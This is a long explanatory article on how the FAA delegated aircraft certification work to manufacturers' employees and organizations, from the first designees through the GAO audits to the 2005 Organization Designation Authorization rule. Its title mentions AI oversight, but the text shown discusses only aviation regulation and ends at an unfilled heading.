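# How the FAA delegated aircraft certification to manufacturers before the Boeing 737 MAX, and what it suggests about AI oversight

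## How an American airliner is certified and what the FAA may delegate

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States, and an American manufacturer may not sell a new airliner at home until the FAA has approved it. The agency's staff do only part of the approval work, and engineers, inspectors and pilots employed by the manufacturer do much of the rest on the agency's behalf. Company engineers first took on this role in 1940, and Congress and the FAA gradually expanded it over the next eighty years. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, the public began to ask how the FAA had come to rely on employees of the companies it regulates, and why this had continued for decades despite repeated warnings.

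### Three approvals

An airliner needs three approvals. The type certificate covers the design, including the drawings and specifications, the dimensions, materials and manufacturing processes, and the limits within which crews may operate the aircraft. The production certificate permits the holder of a type certificate, or a licensee, to build aircraft to the approved design. The airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual finished aircraft matches that design and is safe to operate. The FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), the order its staff follow when approving designs, treats the type certificate as the foundation for the other two. A flaw missed during design approval therefore appears in every aircraft built to that design.

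A company that wants to change a certified aircraft can apply for an amended type certificate, which approves the changed design. A major change goes through the same basic process as a new design, but unchanged parts do not need new tests. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA granted the 737 MAX an amended type certificate in March 2017, as the twelfth derivative of a model the agency had first certified in 1967.

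### Showing and finding

To get a design approved, the company, which the FAA calls the applicant, must show compliance. It runs tests, does calculations and writes reports to argue, rule by rule, that the design meets the regulations. The FAA must find compliance, which means deciding whether the company's evidence proves its claims. The agency must also determine that no feature of the aircraft makes it unsafe, so meeting each individual rule is not enough for approval.

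Producing data is separate from showing compliance. In the FAA's example, a company wants to reuse a part from one helicopter on a new one. The old test data remain valid but may not be adequate for the new helicopter, so the company has to show compliance again.

The FAA may delegate part of the work of finding compliance, but the company shows compliance either way. When the FAA delegates, a designee judges the evidence in place of an agency engineer. A designee is a private person or organization that the FAA has authorized to do approval work on its behalf. At a large manufacturer, designees are usually company employees. *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification*, which the FAA wrote with three industry associations, says that the company's engineers apply the regulations to show compliance and designees apply the same regulations to find it. Designees may also help show compliance,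 provided that they and the company understand the two functions as distinct.

The FAA acknowledges in its order that delegation "often makes discussions of FAA duties ambiguous". The order therefore lets an authorized designee perform any action it assigns to an FAA engineer, inspector or pilot, unless the text specifies otherwise. As a result, a reader cannot always tell from the procedure whether an FAA employee or a designee will do the work.

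### One bracket, two checkers

Suppose a manufacturer designs a new metal bracket to hold an electrical unit above the passenger cabin. The drawings specify its shape, its alloy and how the factory machines it. One of the rules that apply to the bracket requires it to carry a certain load without breaking.

The company starts with a certification plan, which sets out how it will show that this part of the design meets the rules. Here it might propose a calculation and a pull test. FAA staff should agree with the plan before they approve or witness any test, and around this time they also decide which findings to make themselves. Suppose they keep the findings on the bracket. The company writes a test plan with an equipment list, a step-by-step procedure and a pass mark, and an FAA engineer approves it. The company then inspects the test bracket and signs a statement that it matches the drawings.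 An FAA inspector checks this before the test begins, because testing a bracket thicker than the one in the drawings would not show that the design is strong enough. During the pull test, an FAA witness confirms that the company followed the approved procedure and signs a record of the result.

The company then writes a report that combines the calculation and the test and explains why they satisfy the rule. The FAA engineer must judge whether the data are accurate, whether they apply to this bracket, and whether the calculation violates its own assumptions. Using a respected method of analysis is not enough, and the agency keeps no list of acceptable methods. If the report passes this review, the engineer makes the finding of compliance. Once all the findings for the design are complete, the FAA issues the type certificate. The FAA says such programmes typically last three to five years.

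If a company designee handles the same bracket, the drawings, plan, test and report stay the same. The designee is a specialist, like the FAA engineer. In a sample plan the FAA has published, one designee signs for structures and another for electrical systems. The designee may approve the test plan, watch the test, read a colleague's report and make the finding.

Whether anyone at the FAA also reads the report depends on how the agency has classified the finding. The FAA accepts some findings with no further review. It delegates others but may review them, with anything from a quick look at the designee's submission to a complete evaluation of the designee's methods. It makes the rest itself, and the designee can at most recommend approval. FAA staff should not tell the company which delegated findings they intend to review.

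Approval by a designee and approval by an FAA engineer produce almost the same file. The FAA engineer knows what the report contains. The designee probably knows the bracket better than the engineer ever will, having perhaps talked to its designer for months and heard which supplier had trouble with the alloy. But the designee, unlike the FAA engineer, is paid by the company waiting for the signature.

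The FAA can easily delegate approval of a bracket, but the order requires its direct involvement in decisions critical to safety. A few matters always stay with the agency. These include special conditions, which are rules the FAA writes for features that existing regulations do not cover, and judgements that a design is as safe as a rule is meant to make it even though it does not literally comply. Staff decide what else to keep by weighing the complexity of the requirement, the company's experience and their own confidence in the designees. They should treat the rest as acceptable for delegation.

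Much therefore depends on a decision that staff make early, and the order warns that planners have limited information at that point. If the electrical unit doubles in weight a year later, a decision to delegate that was sound for the old bracket may be wrong for the new one. The company must revise its plan after a major design change, but someone has to recognize the change as major, and the right FAA engineer has to hear about it. The FAA also tells staff who get involved in a delegated finding, whether for oversight or to learn the product, to plan their involvement so that it doesn't delay the project.

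### Why regulators delegate

The most obvious reason for delegating is a shortage of staff. The FAA writes that heavy workloads limit its staff to "a small fraction" of certification activities. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a finding by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, based on FAA data, that four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. This figure counts activities without weighing their importance. A regulator could still do its job by keeping the right 6 percent, but it is harder to tell whether the FAA did so.

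The more durable reason for delegation is knowledge, because a company that has spent years on a design employs people who know it in more detail than an outside inspector can learn from reports. The committee, whose report is otherwise severe on the FAA, acknowledges that aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason. The FAA delegated more as aircraft grew more complex. More money from Congress would ease a staff shortage but do less to close the gap in knowledge, since the people who best understand a new system are mostly the people who built it.

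According to its own chronology of the programme, the FAA also justified each expansion by saying that designees would serve the public faster than the agency could and that government costs would fall. For one expansion, it added that staff who no longer did routine approvals could turn to other work affecting safety. This argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the agency keeps the posts and redirects the time, and the aim of cutting government costs works against that.

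The third edition of the joint guide by the FAA and industry associations described a transition beyond the existing degree of delegation, to "progressively less direct involvement of the FAA" in a company's compliance work. One of the fourteen people on the guide's team worked for the agency. In the final stage, called "Applicant Showing Only", the FAA would accept a competent company's data as compliant without review by its own staff or by a designee. For a part such as a bracket, the company's report would be final, and nobody would make a separate finding of compliance. The guide argued that companies would earn this by demonstrating competence, that the FAA could concentrate on riskier areas, and that faster, cheaper certification would bring safety improvements into service sooner. This approach depends on the FAA being able to recognize competence with little direct involvement, and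 to notice when a company loses it.

### What the FAA keeps, and whether it can use it

The FAA remains legally responsible for certification when it delegates the work. It issues the type certificate itself, and according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of new designs. When the FAA authorizes a whole company to act for it, the federal regulation *Organization Designation Authorization* (eCFR, 2005) lets it reserve findings for itself, inspect at any time and end the arrangement for any reason.

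These are strong powers, but using them takes regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, information and practical power a regulator needs to check a product itself and refuse approval. To overrule the designee on the bracket, the FAA would need an engineer who had time to read the report, knew enough about metal structures to spot a bad assumption, and had been told that the electrical unit had become heavier. The engineer's managers would also have to stand by a refusal while the company had aircraft waiting for delivery. If any of these is missing, the right to inspect at any time is of little use.

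Capacity may also help explain why delegation lasts. An agency that stops making a certain kind of finding has less reason to hire people who can make it, and its existing engineers get less practice. After a few years, the shortage that justified the delegation has grown, which strengthens the case for delegating more. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, but only the record of each expansion can show whether it happened at the FAA.

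Delegation can vary in four ways. First, the FAA can appoint the bracket's designee by name, or it can approve a procedure by which the company appoints its own people. Second, some designees deal directly with an FAA engineer, while others report to a company manager who may also care about the delivery date. Third, the company or the checker may have different reporting duties. A duty to report parts that turn out to be unsafe is much narrower than a duty to report every change that might have altered the agency's decision to delegate. Fourth, the regulator may or may not still be able to do the work itself. This matters most when trust breaks down, because an agency that takes back a company's powers must either make the findings with its own people or leave the aircraft waiting.

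## Company employees as government designees, 1927 to 2004

The first private people to do official approval work in American aviation were doctors. According to the FAA's chronology, the government appointed fifty of them in 1927 as aviation medical examiners, who decide whether pilots are fit to fly. This differs from an FAA page from 2006, according to which private people began examining, testing and inspecting aircraft that year, but the chronology is more specific. The doctors had no aircraft to sell, but company employees became designees in 1940, which created the conflict of interest that later worried Congress.

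### From single engineers to whole companies

Congress had considered bringing the private sector into certification in a 1938 law. The first Designated Engineering Representatives and Designated Manufacturing Inspection Representatives followed two years later. Engineering designees could witness tests and approve technical data, and manufacturing designees checked that parts and finished aircraft matched the design. Both programmes were first meant to help the staff of the Civil Aeronautics Administration, the FAA's predecessor. Congress clarified the law in 1950, partly because the government was "clearly in need of private sector expertise" to keep pace with the industry.

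The bigger change came in the 1950s, when the government began to delegate to companies as well as to people. Under a delegation option authorization, a manufacturer could run most or all of the required tests and certify the results itself. The government then issued the type certificate based largely on the company's statement that its aircraft met the rules. The FAA's chronology dates the first authorization to 1956. A joint industry and FAA group that drafted a new delegation rule in 1998 put the start of the scheme in the early 1950s and attributed it to the industry's rapid growth and a shortage of government engineers. The group's papers are in the FAA's *Delegation Systems Working Group* (1993).

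The scheme covered makers of small aeroplanes, gliders, some helicopters, small engines and some propellers. The FAA granted two exemptions to makers of large aircraft, but the makers never used them. Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed, which built the airliners, continued to work through individual designees.

Congress created the FAA in the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 and let it delegate certification work to any properly qualified private person, including examinations, inspections, tests and the issuing of certificates. The FAA's regulations under this power followed in 1962, and the agency soon used it for work on aircraft already in service. A company that makes a major alteration to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, and in the mid-1950s the industry had complained about how long these took. A committee of modification businesses proposed letting the engineering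 staffs of approved repair stations approve major alterations and issue the certificates. The FAA adopted the idea in 1965 and called the authorized companies designated alteration stations.

The FAA did much the same for repairs in 1978. Until then, an airline with a damaged aircraft needed the agency's case-by-case approval for the data behind a major repair. The FAA called this "especially burdensome" and let qualified airlines and repair stations develop and use their own data. Its job became checking that these companies stayed competent and honest.

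The agency also widened the powers of manufacturing designees in 1969 and again in 1979. By 1998 they could issue the first airworthiness certificate for an aircraft their employer had built. In 1980 the FAA appointed its first engineering designees for acoustics, and in 1983 it created Designated Airworthiness Representatives to handle a growing number of requests for inspections and certificates. It later interpreted the 1983 rule as allowing organizations as well as individuals to hold this role.

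In 1965 and 1978, the FAA was responding to companies that were losing money while they waited, and it made its usual promise of faster service and lower government costs. The companies could calculate what the delay cost them, but the effect of a slightly weaker check was hard to measure.

### How the FAA supervised an individual designee

Large manufacturers nominated engineers, and the director of the FAA's regional office appointed them if satisfied with their character, qualifications and experience. Nominees were usually senior people with 15 to 20 years of experience, and many supervised others. A committee of outside experts described this system in *Type Certification and Rule Making*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1980 report on aircraft safety. The committee found that engineers wanted the job because their colleagues respected those who held it.

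The designee and the FAA office agreed on which kinds of data the designee could approve, and an engineer at that office oversaw the work. After checking a stress calculation, for example, a structures designee signed a standard form stating that the data complied with particular regulations and sent the papers to the FAA, whose engineer could accept or question them. The designation lasted a year unless the FAA withdrew it sooner, and the agency could then renew it.

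The company set the designee's pay and promotion, but the designee answered to a government engineer for the delegated work. If a manager pressed for a signature, the designee could call someone outside the company who already knew the work. But the rules varied between regional offices, because the FAA had no national handbook for engineering designees until September 1979. One office might define a designee's authority by engineering specialty, and another by part of the aircraft.

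According to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004), when a company itself held a delegation, the FAA checked that it had the staff and procedures for the task, and the company oversaw the employees who did the work. The FAA later moved the large manufacturers to this arrangement too.

### The hearing of 1973

In January 1972 Congressman Jack Brooks, chairman of a House subcommittee on government activities, asked the head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency and now the Government Accountability Office, for an audit. Brooks had what he called "fragmentary information" that manufacturers were certifying their own products, and he thought they might have "grossly abused" this authority.

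In its report to Brooks, GAO looked at light aircraft because makers of large ones were not eligible for the delegation option. Accidents involving mainly light aircraft killed about 1,200 people a year in the United States at the time. Manufacturers or their employees had done the compliance testing for most of the aircraft GAO examined, and all of these aircraft later turned out to have design weaknesses, which often took years to correct. One company learned in 1961 that certain manoeuvres could starve some of its models of fuel. The FAA first recorded the problem in 1965 and required warning placards in 1968. The company announced an optional modification kit in 1972.

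Another manufacturer found stall and spin problems in a prototype in 1962 and only partly fixed them. In 1964 FAA regional officials indicated that the aircraft did not comply with the regulations. The agency then debated the issue internally for years, and the manufacturer announced a further modification in 1970.

GAO thought vague regulations were part of the problem. Under the delegation option, a manufacturer decided what a rule meant and then whether its aircraft met it. If the FAA read the rule differently, the two might discover the disagreement only after customers were flying the aircraft. A consultant to the Department of Transportation had warned in 1972 that a test pilot on the manufacturer's payroll would very rarely insist on the best possible flying qualities unless a critical user pushed for them too. GAO saw advantages in delegation but recommended that the FAA participate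 fully in flight tests and other critical tests before certifying a new or modified light aircraft.

Some manufacturers replied that they would have acted no differently, and no sooner, with the FAA involved. GAO's evidence couldn't settle whether they were right, because GAO had chosen most of the aircraft for their known handling problems, and the government had taken a direct part in certifying some of them. The study showed that delegated certification let flaws through and that the FAA was slow to get them fixed, but it didn't show that direct certification would have caught more.

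The FAA's chronology quotes three speakers from the subcommittee's 1973 hearing. Brooks said that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves" and that such a procedure needed "exceptionally critical oversight". The FAA Administrator answered that the 1958 Act had recognized a "practical necessity" to use the private sector's technical abilities in complex certification programmes. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, said the safety problems his agency had seen were, with one exception, too isolated to support general conclusions. He attributed them to how delegation was carried out rather than to the concept.

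These positions were closer than they sound, because Brooks asked for better oversight and, in the words the FAA quotes, did not call for an end to delegation. The chairman's distinction between concept and implementation is hard to accept without limits. Delegation was supposed to be safe because the FAA supervised it, so good supervision was part of the concept. If the agency kept failing to supervise delegation well, that would eventually count against the concept too.

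### The committee of 1980

In May 1979 a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 crashed after take-off from Chicago, killing 273 people. The press was soon asking whether the FAA was too close to the industry. That December Washington Monthly (1979) complained that manufacturers' employees performed most inspections of their own companies' products. It also claimed that after an earlier DC-10 lost a cargo door, the FAA had ordered no modification for fear of hurting McDonnell Douglas financially. The second charge was about the FAA's unwillingness to act, which would have been a problem even if government inspectors had done all the work.

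The Secretary of Transportation asked for an outside review, and a National Academy of Sciences committee carried it out. The committee found that Boeing expected to have about 4,000 engineers on its new 767 at the peak of the design effort, while an FAA team certifying a new airliner had 20 to 30 professionals, most of whom had other duties. Lockheed estimated that certifying one wide-body airliner required submitting about 300,000 drawings and changes and 2,000 engineering reports. No government team of that size could read them all, and the committee called the designee system "not only appropriate but indispensable".

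The committee took the conflict of interest seriously, as a problem of appearance and possibly of fact, but thought there were enough checks on it. It reasoned that engineers cared about their professional reputations, and that companies needed safe products and would have wanted senior engineers to do most of these reviews anyway. FAA staff also supervised the designees, and the agency kept the most critical decisions for itself. According to the committee's list, these included the approval of every test proposal and of every analysis of what would happen if something failed.

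The last two safeguards needed a capable FAA, but the committee found that industry engineers were more competent and up to date than the agency's. Near the end of a project, designees sent in stacks of reports and calculations, and FAA staff usually gave the substance only a cursory review. They raised sensible questions, but they concentrated on details and seldom asked whether a rule was adequate for a new design. Staff told the committee they feared their supervisors would not support them if they went beyond the exact letter of a regulation. In the region responsible for Douglas and Lockheed, posts including director, deputy director and chief engineer had been vacant for nearly a year. Nine months after the Chicago crash, engineers in the region responsible for Boeing had received no formal briefing on the technical issues.

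The committee wanted the FAA to bring half to three-quarters of its 318 aerospace engineers and 50 test pilots into one central engineering organization, starting with 20 to 30 outstanding specialists. Its staff would examine a design at a few important stages, ask hard questions about its basic concepts and check a small sample of the data. The committee was confident that such a team could judge a wing without knowing every drawing. It therefore proposed to keep company designees and greatly strengthen the government's review of their work.

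### What GAO counted in 1993

Thirteen years later, GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993) also examined the certification of airliners. Kenneth Mead (1993), who directed GAO's work on transportation, presented the findings to a House subcommittee that October. He said that between 1980 and 1992 the number of designees working on new airliner designs rose from 299 to 1,287, while the number of FAA engineers and test pilots responsible for those designs rose from 89 to 117. The ratio of designees to FAA staff on those designs therefore rose from about three to one to eleven to one.

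The FAA also delegated a larger share of the work. FAA staff estimated that in the early 1980s they had delegated 70 to 75 percent of certification activities. An internal study put the figure at 95 percent for the Boeing 747-400, which the FAA certified in 1989. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an estimate from memory and the second covers only one aircraft. The kind of work delegated is better evidence of the change. GAO found that FAA staff no longer approved test plans or analyses of hypothetical system failures, although in 1980 the committee had relied on the FAA keeping both tasks.

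In theory the FAA delegated routine work and concentrated on what was new and critical, but on the 747-400 it delegated some of the most novel work because it was too new for the agency's engineers to understand. They did not understand the flight management system, which ran the navigation and monitored other systems, so they delegated approval of the whole system to Boeing's designees. They also knew little about ten other systems, including the brakes, and delegated key analyses of them, which the agency had kept for itself on earlier projects.

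Mead's staffing figures suggest that the gap would keep widening. Of the twelve engineers who approved aircraft software in the Seattle and Los Angeles offices, only one had attended a software course in fiscal years 1990 to 1992. The share of engineers in Seattle's systems and equipment branch with at least six years of certification experience fell from 58 percent in 1987 to about 17 percent by April 1993. Engineers who wanted promotion had to leave the certification unit. Boeing officials said that each new project brought new FAA staff whom they had to "educate".

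But GAO thought the process generally produced safe designs, and it credited the manufacturers. Of the 122 accidents between 1983 and 1992 that damaged an aircraft beyond economic repair and had identified causes, investigators attributed 16 to the aircraft's design, systems or structure and 84 to crew errors. Mead considered it unclear how much FAA staff contributed to this record. He described the 1991 crash of a Boeing 767 in Thailand, which killed 223 people after a thrust reverser deployed in flight. The investigators concluded that nobody had used flight and wind tunnel tests to verify the consequences of a high-speed deployment. The American representative on the investigation told GAO that the FAA had added little value to that part of the certification.

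FAA experts could still influence a manufacturer's work. One of the agency's in-house experts heard from an industry source that the proposed design of the Boeing 777 left out "crack stoppers", devices that keep cracks in the fuselage from growing to a dangerous size. He intervened, and by his account Boeing began reviewing its testing in that area. The FAA engineer on the project had not consulted him because she saw no problem, and she had no guidance on when to do so. Others in the agency were content to leave the 777 to Boeing. *Is The FAA Up To The Job?*, an article on the agency's relations with manufacturers, quotes an executive in the FAA's Seattle office on who should run the aircraft's tests: "It is their program. I didn't spend a dime on it."

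### Whether anyone was alarmed, and what became of the warnings

Brooks objected strongly to letting manufacturers certify their own aircraft, and FAA officials told GAO in the early 1970s that they had recently become more involved in delegated certification. Yet in the ten years after the hearing, the agency added the repair authority and two new kinds of designee, and widened the powers of manufacturing designees. The delegation option lasted until 2009, when the FAA ended it along with the alteration and repair schemes and began to replace them with a single programme.

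The later reviewers worried more about the agency's declining ability to check the work than about any one step. The FAA acted on only part of their advice. It had announced a corps of in-house experts, the National Resource Specialists, in 1979, before the committee reported. By 1993 the FAA had identified a need for 23 of them, authorized 11 posts and filled 8. It said it could not attract qualified people. The larger reform did not happen, and Mead told Congress that the agency had responded to growing complexity by delegating more. An internal study in 1987 found the certification staff three to five years behind industry and recommended structured training. Officials blamed budget constraints for the agency's failure to respond.

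Only the FAA's own 1989 review concluded that delegation had reached the limit of what the agency could properly manage, and that any more would weaken its understanding of what designees were doing. GAO found no FAA action in response. Over the next three and a half years, the number of designees for airliners rose by an average of 90 a year, and the certification staff by an average of 3.

The FAA did more in response to the 1993 report. According to GAO, it issued guidance in 1995 and 1996 on which functions its staff must perform and how they should evaluate engineering designees. It also wrote a training plan, decided it needed 18 specialists and had hired two more by July 1996. GAO marked all its recommendations as implemented. But GAO had asked for a clearer role for FAA staff, more experts and better training. It had not asked the FAA to delegate a smaller share of the work or hire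 many more engineers, so the FAA could follow every recommendation and still delegate 95 percent.

In March 1993, six months before GAO's report, the FAA announced that it had met no "significant difficulties" in 41 years of delegating to organizations, and saw an opportunity to extend delegation to companies that were not yet eligible. It set up a working group, led by Webster Heath of Boeing, which produced the 1998 draft rule. The group cited GAO's findings on the FAA's growing workload and argued that new technology and shrinking budgets had made designees essential. GAO had treated the FAA's dependence on designees as a weakness that the agency needed to fix.

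Congress had other ways to pay for expertise. In 1992 GAO had pointed out that several European authorities charged manufacturers for certification, while the FAA charged nothing and relied on company-employed designees for much of the work. Expert advice also moved towards delegation. The National Academies' *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) included a draft law under which the FAA could examine a design organization's competence and then authorize it to certify compliance itself. The 1980 committee had wanted a stronger central team instead.

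By 2004 the FAA had about 13,600 designees in 18 programmes, including 2,725 engineering designees and nearly 5,000 medical examiners like those of 1927. Designees did more than 90 percent of the FAA's certification work, which covers pilots and mechanics as well as aircraft. GAO reported that FAA headquarters had evaluated only 6 of the 18 programmes in seven years. GAO found no systematic safety problems as a result, but warned that the FAA could not be sure designees were following its standards. FAA officials generally agreed with GAO's recommendations and were planning, partly at the direction of Congress, to rely more on organizations and less on individual designees.

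## The 2005 rule and the 2018 law that widened delegation

The FAA's plan to rely more on organizations began with the working group it set up in 1993 under the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, which it had created two years earlier to involve the public in writing its rules. The committee met in public, but the working group met in private, and several of the group's members were designees. In its 1998 draft rule, the group argued that designated organizations' approvals were as good as the FAA's own and called the public perception of a possible conflict of interest "erroneous". It credited the system's integrity to the way the FAA selected and appointed designees, yet its draft would have left most of that selection to companies.

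The committee sent the draft to the FAA in October 1998 and asked for quick action. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2004) formally proposed the rule more than five years later. The FAA (2005) published the final rule, which created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), on 13 October 2005. General Electric's engine business, a member of the committee, was pleased that the agency had kept the spirit of the recommendations. The FAA said it had considered no alternatives, because it had developed the proposal with the committee, and commenters had suggested no alternative except keeping the existing system.

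Everyone involved expected the rule to free FAA staff for more important work, but they disagreed widely about how much time it would free. The agency had spent about 130,000 hours certifying a recent large airliner. The working group estimated that under an ODA the agency could have moved 110,000 of those hours to the safety of aircraft already in service. In 2004 the FAA put the figure at only 13,000 to 26,000 hours. The agency would have kept about 15 percent of its involvement in a new airliner by the group's estimate, and at least 80 percent by its own. The final rule set no minimum for FAA involvement, so either outcome was possible.

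### More companies and more functions

The older schemes for organizations covered 189 authorizations in 2005, most of them for inspecting products or for modifying and repairing aircraft. Only six manufacturers, four of aircraft and two of propellers, held the delegation option, which did not cover large airliners. The new rule had no size limit, so a company that built airliners could now hold authority over their design as an organization. In November 2006, the FAA began accepting applications for ODAs and stopped accepting them under most of the old schemes. The old authorizations ended three years later.

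The rule also dropped the requirement that a company hold an FAA certificate, so even a group of consulting engineers could apply. The FAA planned to let applicants without certificates approve only technical data for major repairs and alterations. Outside aircraft design, the rule let organizations issue some pilot certificates and do the checks needed to certify crop-spraying businesses and operators of helicopters that carry external loads. The 2004 proposal had also included parachuting, but the FAA removed it after agreeing with the United States Parachute Association that less experienced outsiders could harm the sport's safety record.

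The proposed version of the 2005 rule listed the functions a company might perform. The FAA deleted the list from the final rule, reasoning that nobody could foresee every function suitable for delegation. It gave itself power to delegate any function the statute allowed and put the details in internal orders, which it could revise without a new rule. One commenter wanted the regulation to name the inherently governmental functions that no company could perform. The agency declined, saying that its delegation rules define only what designees may do.

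This left the boundary between the company and the government easier to move. The working group's draft had reserved issuing type certificates and making certain findings, such as those on special conditions, for government employees. In 2004 the FAA said it would not delegate these functions "at this time" and might later delegate some of the functions on its list, which also included amended type certificates.

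### From supervising people to supervising a company

Under the individual system, a designee who approved the stress calculation for a bracket answered to a particular FAA engineer. Under an ODA, the company receives the authorization and creates an ODA unit, a group of at least two people who perform the delegated functions. An administrator who also works for the company runs the unit. The FAA approves the unit's procedures and periodically checks whether they work. In the 2004 proposal, the FAA said it intended to focus on the performance of the company's system rather than the activities of individuals. The agency could still have a particular person removed from delegated work.

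This appealed to the FAA because a large manufacturer might have hundreds of designees, and each one took time to appoint, renew and supervise. With an ODA, the agency could deal with one organization, which would have to audit itself, train its people and keep records in a standard form. Some companies needed these requirements. When the FAA telephoned eight organizations that had volunteered for a prototype of the programme, five had no scheduled refresher training.

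But the FAA would know less about the people doing the work. It had appointed individual designees itself, and the working group wanted companies to choose the members of their own units. Under the 1998 draft, a company would have listed the unit's positions in its manual and changed the people who held them without FAA approval. Only a change of administrator would have required a change to the manual. In 2004 the agency rejected this part of the draft. It said it would keep approving staff changes while it gained experience with the new system, but expected to leave them to qualified companies eventually.

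Boeing, Piper Aircraft and the Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade body, then complained that reviewing individual unit members contradicted the idea of supervising a system. The FAA left the text of the rule unchanged but conceded much of their point, saying it would let experienced organizations appoint members with minimal FAA involvement. A company would submit names before its own full evaluation so that the agency could object, and the FAA would review the company's choices until the company had shown that it could choose well. After that, the agency might not review qualifications at all. It also let people who already held authority in the older organizational schemes move into ODA units without a new review.

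A company can judge its engineers better than a government office can, and it has good reason to want competent people in the unit. It also knows which engineers give in easily to pressure. When the FAA helped choose designees, someone with no stake in the delivery schedule considered each appointment, though this did not guarantee independence.

### What the safeguards could catch

The FAA set out the safeguards in Part 183, subpart D, of the federal aviation regulations. The current text on eCFR is almost the same as the 2005 version, except that the FAA removed references to the older schemes in 2011.

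To qualify, a company needs enough facilities, resources and staff, as well as experience with both the FAA's procedures and the work it wants to do. The FAA must also see a need for the delegation. The agency refused to let new companies qualify based on their employees' experience elsewhere, because it wanted people who had worked with each other and with the FAA. These requirements keep out companies without a record, but they are less useful against an experienced company that gradually gets worse. The FAA relied partly on expiry dates to address that problem. Boeing, General Electric and Gulfstream wanted an authorization to last until the agency revoked it or the company gave it up, but the FAA insisted on renewals so that it could reassess performance.

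Each company must also write a procedures manual, which the FAA approves before granting the authorization. The manual lists which functions the unit may perform and how, what training its members need, and how the company audits it. An inspector can compare the manual with what the unit did and find a missing test record or an approval outside the unit's authority. That comparison is much less likely to reveal that an engineer followed every step for the bracket but accepted a bad assumption in the stress calculation.

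Some limits apply automatically. If the unit loses staff or facilities it needs for a function, it must stop performing that function until the company has notified the FAA and the change has the approval the manual requires. The company has 48 hours to report any change that could affect its ability to meet the regulation. A unit member may not issue an approval until the FAA has made any findings it reserved for itself.

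These rules would cover the departure of the unit's only structures specialist, but not a piece of electrical equipment that doubled in weight after the FAA had delegated the finding on its bracket, because the company would be as well qualified as before. Subpart D contains no specific duty to report a design change that might alter the FAA's decision to delegate. The FAA would have to learn about the change through the certification plan or from somebody on the project.

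The company must give unit members enough authority to do their work and ensure that no conflicting duties or other interference affects their work. When Raytheon Aircraft and the General Aviation Manufacturers Association asked why this wording differed from an earlier FAA order, the agency kept it because it also prohibited interference by the company itself. This gives the FAA grounds to act against a manager who presses an engineer to sign, if it learns of the pressure. But the regulation makes the company responsible for preventing its own interference and does not specifically require anyone to report interference to the FAA.

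The rule also leaves the structure of the unit largely to the company. The FAA continued to let members work for the unit on some tasks and for ordinary company managers on others. It said in its proposal that a unit would report to managers senior enough to protect it from pressure, but the final regulation doesn't require this. A designer could therefore help show compliance on one system and find compliance on another on the same day, with the same manager writing the annual review.

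The FAA may inspect the company's facilities, products and records at any time. The company must keep the data behind each design approval, and the record of the member's decision, for as long as it holds the authorization. It must keep its own audits and the resulting corrections for five years. Two commenters wanted two years instead, but the FAA planned to evaluate each company about every two years, so evidence could have disappeared before inspectors arrived. Good records let an inspector establish who approved the bracket and on what data, but they are unlikely to show informal pressure, such as a passing remark about how long the approval was taking.

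After an aircraft enters service, the company must monitor reported problems and tell the FAA about conditions that could be unsafe or break the rules. The 2004 proposal would have required the ODA unit to investigate safety concerns before doing its other delegated work. The Aerospace Industries Association worried that the FAA might use this clause to hold up other projects. The FAA agreed that the clause could be misinterpreted and removed the priority. It also made the company as a whole responsible for investigating, arguing that the unit needed only to judge whether a proposed fix complied. These investigations can reveal a mistake that every earlier check missed, but passengers may already be flying on the aircraft by then.

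### The objections and the FAA's answers

The FAA received 40 comments on the proposal from 36 commenters, of whom 11 generally supported it and 14 generally opposed it. The opponents included two unions that represent FAA staff, the Professional Airways Systems Specialists and the National Air Traffic Controllers Association. United Airlines, which already held two delegations and did not want the paperwork of applying again, also opposed it.

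Several opponents pointed to past problems with designees and argued that the FAA should hire more inspectors instead of creating a new system. The agency accepted that some programmes had run into trouble, but said opponents overstated the problems because they did not realize how widely the government already used designees. It added that the rule did not spend money that could otherwise pay for inspectors, which left open whether Congress should provide more money for them.

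Another commenter predicted that supervising a system would make oversight less specific and technical and eventually reduce safety. The FAA replied that a systems approach already worked for the older organizational schemes and would free staff for tasks more critical to safety. This was thin evidence for airliners, because the manufacturers in those schemes made small aircraft and propellers. The FAA also repeated that designated organizations' approvals equalled its own in quality, citing decades of experience but no measurements, although GAO had found a year earlier that the agency seldom evaluated its designee programmes.

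Some of the companies' suggestions would have made the system stricter. Piper, for example, wanted unit members to receive training similar to that of FAA personnel. The FAA refused to put this in the rule because some members would do limited, repetitive jobs for which it had no training itself. It also turned down a request from International Aero Engines and United Technologies to let companies report only safety-related audit findings.

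The FAA estimated that the rule would save the industry up to $24.9 million between 2006 and 2015, against costs of $12.3 million. The savings would come from fewer delays and easier scheduling. The agency believed the rule would improve safety too, but said in the 2004 proposal that it couldn't calculate by how much.

In its most important answer, the FAA stated that the programme "does not introduce any type of self-certification" and that it relaxed no safety requirement. This was right in several respects. Manufacturers' employees had made most findings for years, the standards stayed the same, and the agency still issued type certificates. Unit members used the government's authority, which the FAA could withdraw with no appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board.

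But the agency also explained that designees are "legally distinct from and act independent of" their employers. This fit individual designees, since the engineer and the company were different legal persons. The final rule, however, changed a definition to make clear that the company itself was the designee and that the unit's members were not. The same company could therefore show that its bracket complied and, as the FAA's designee, find that it did. Only the boundary around the unit separated the two roles, so the FAA's denial of self-certification depended on how well the company maintained that boundary in practice.

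### Congress turns permission into an instruction

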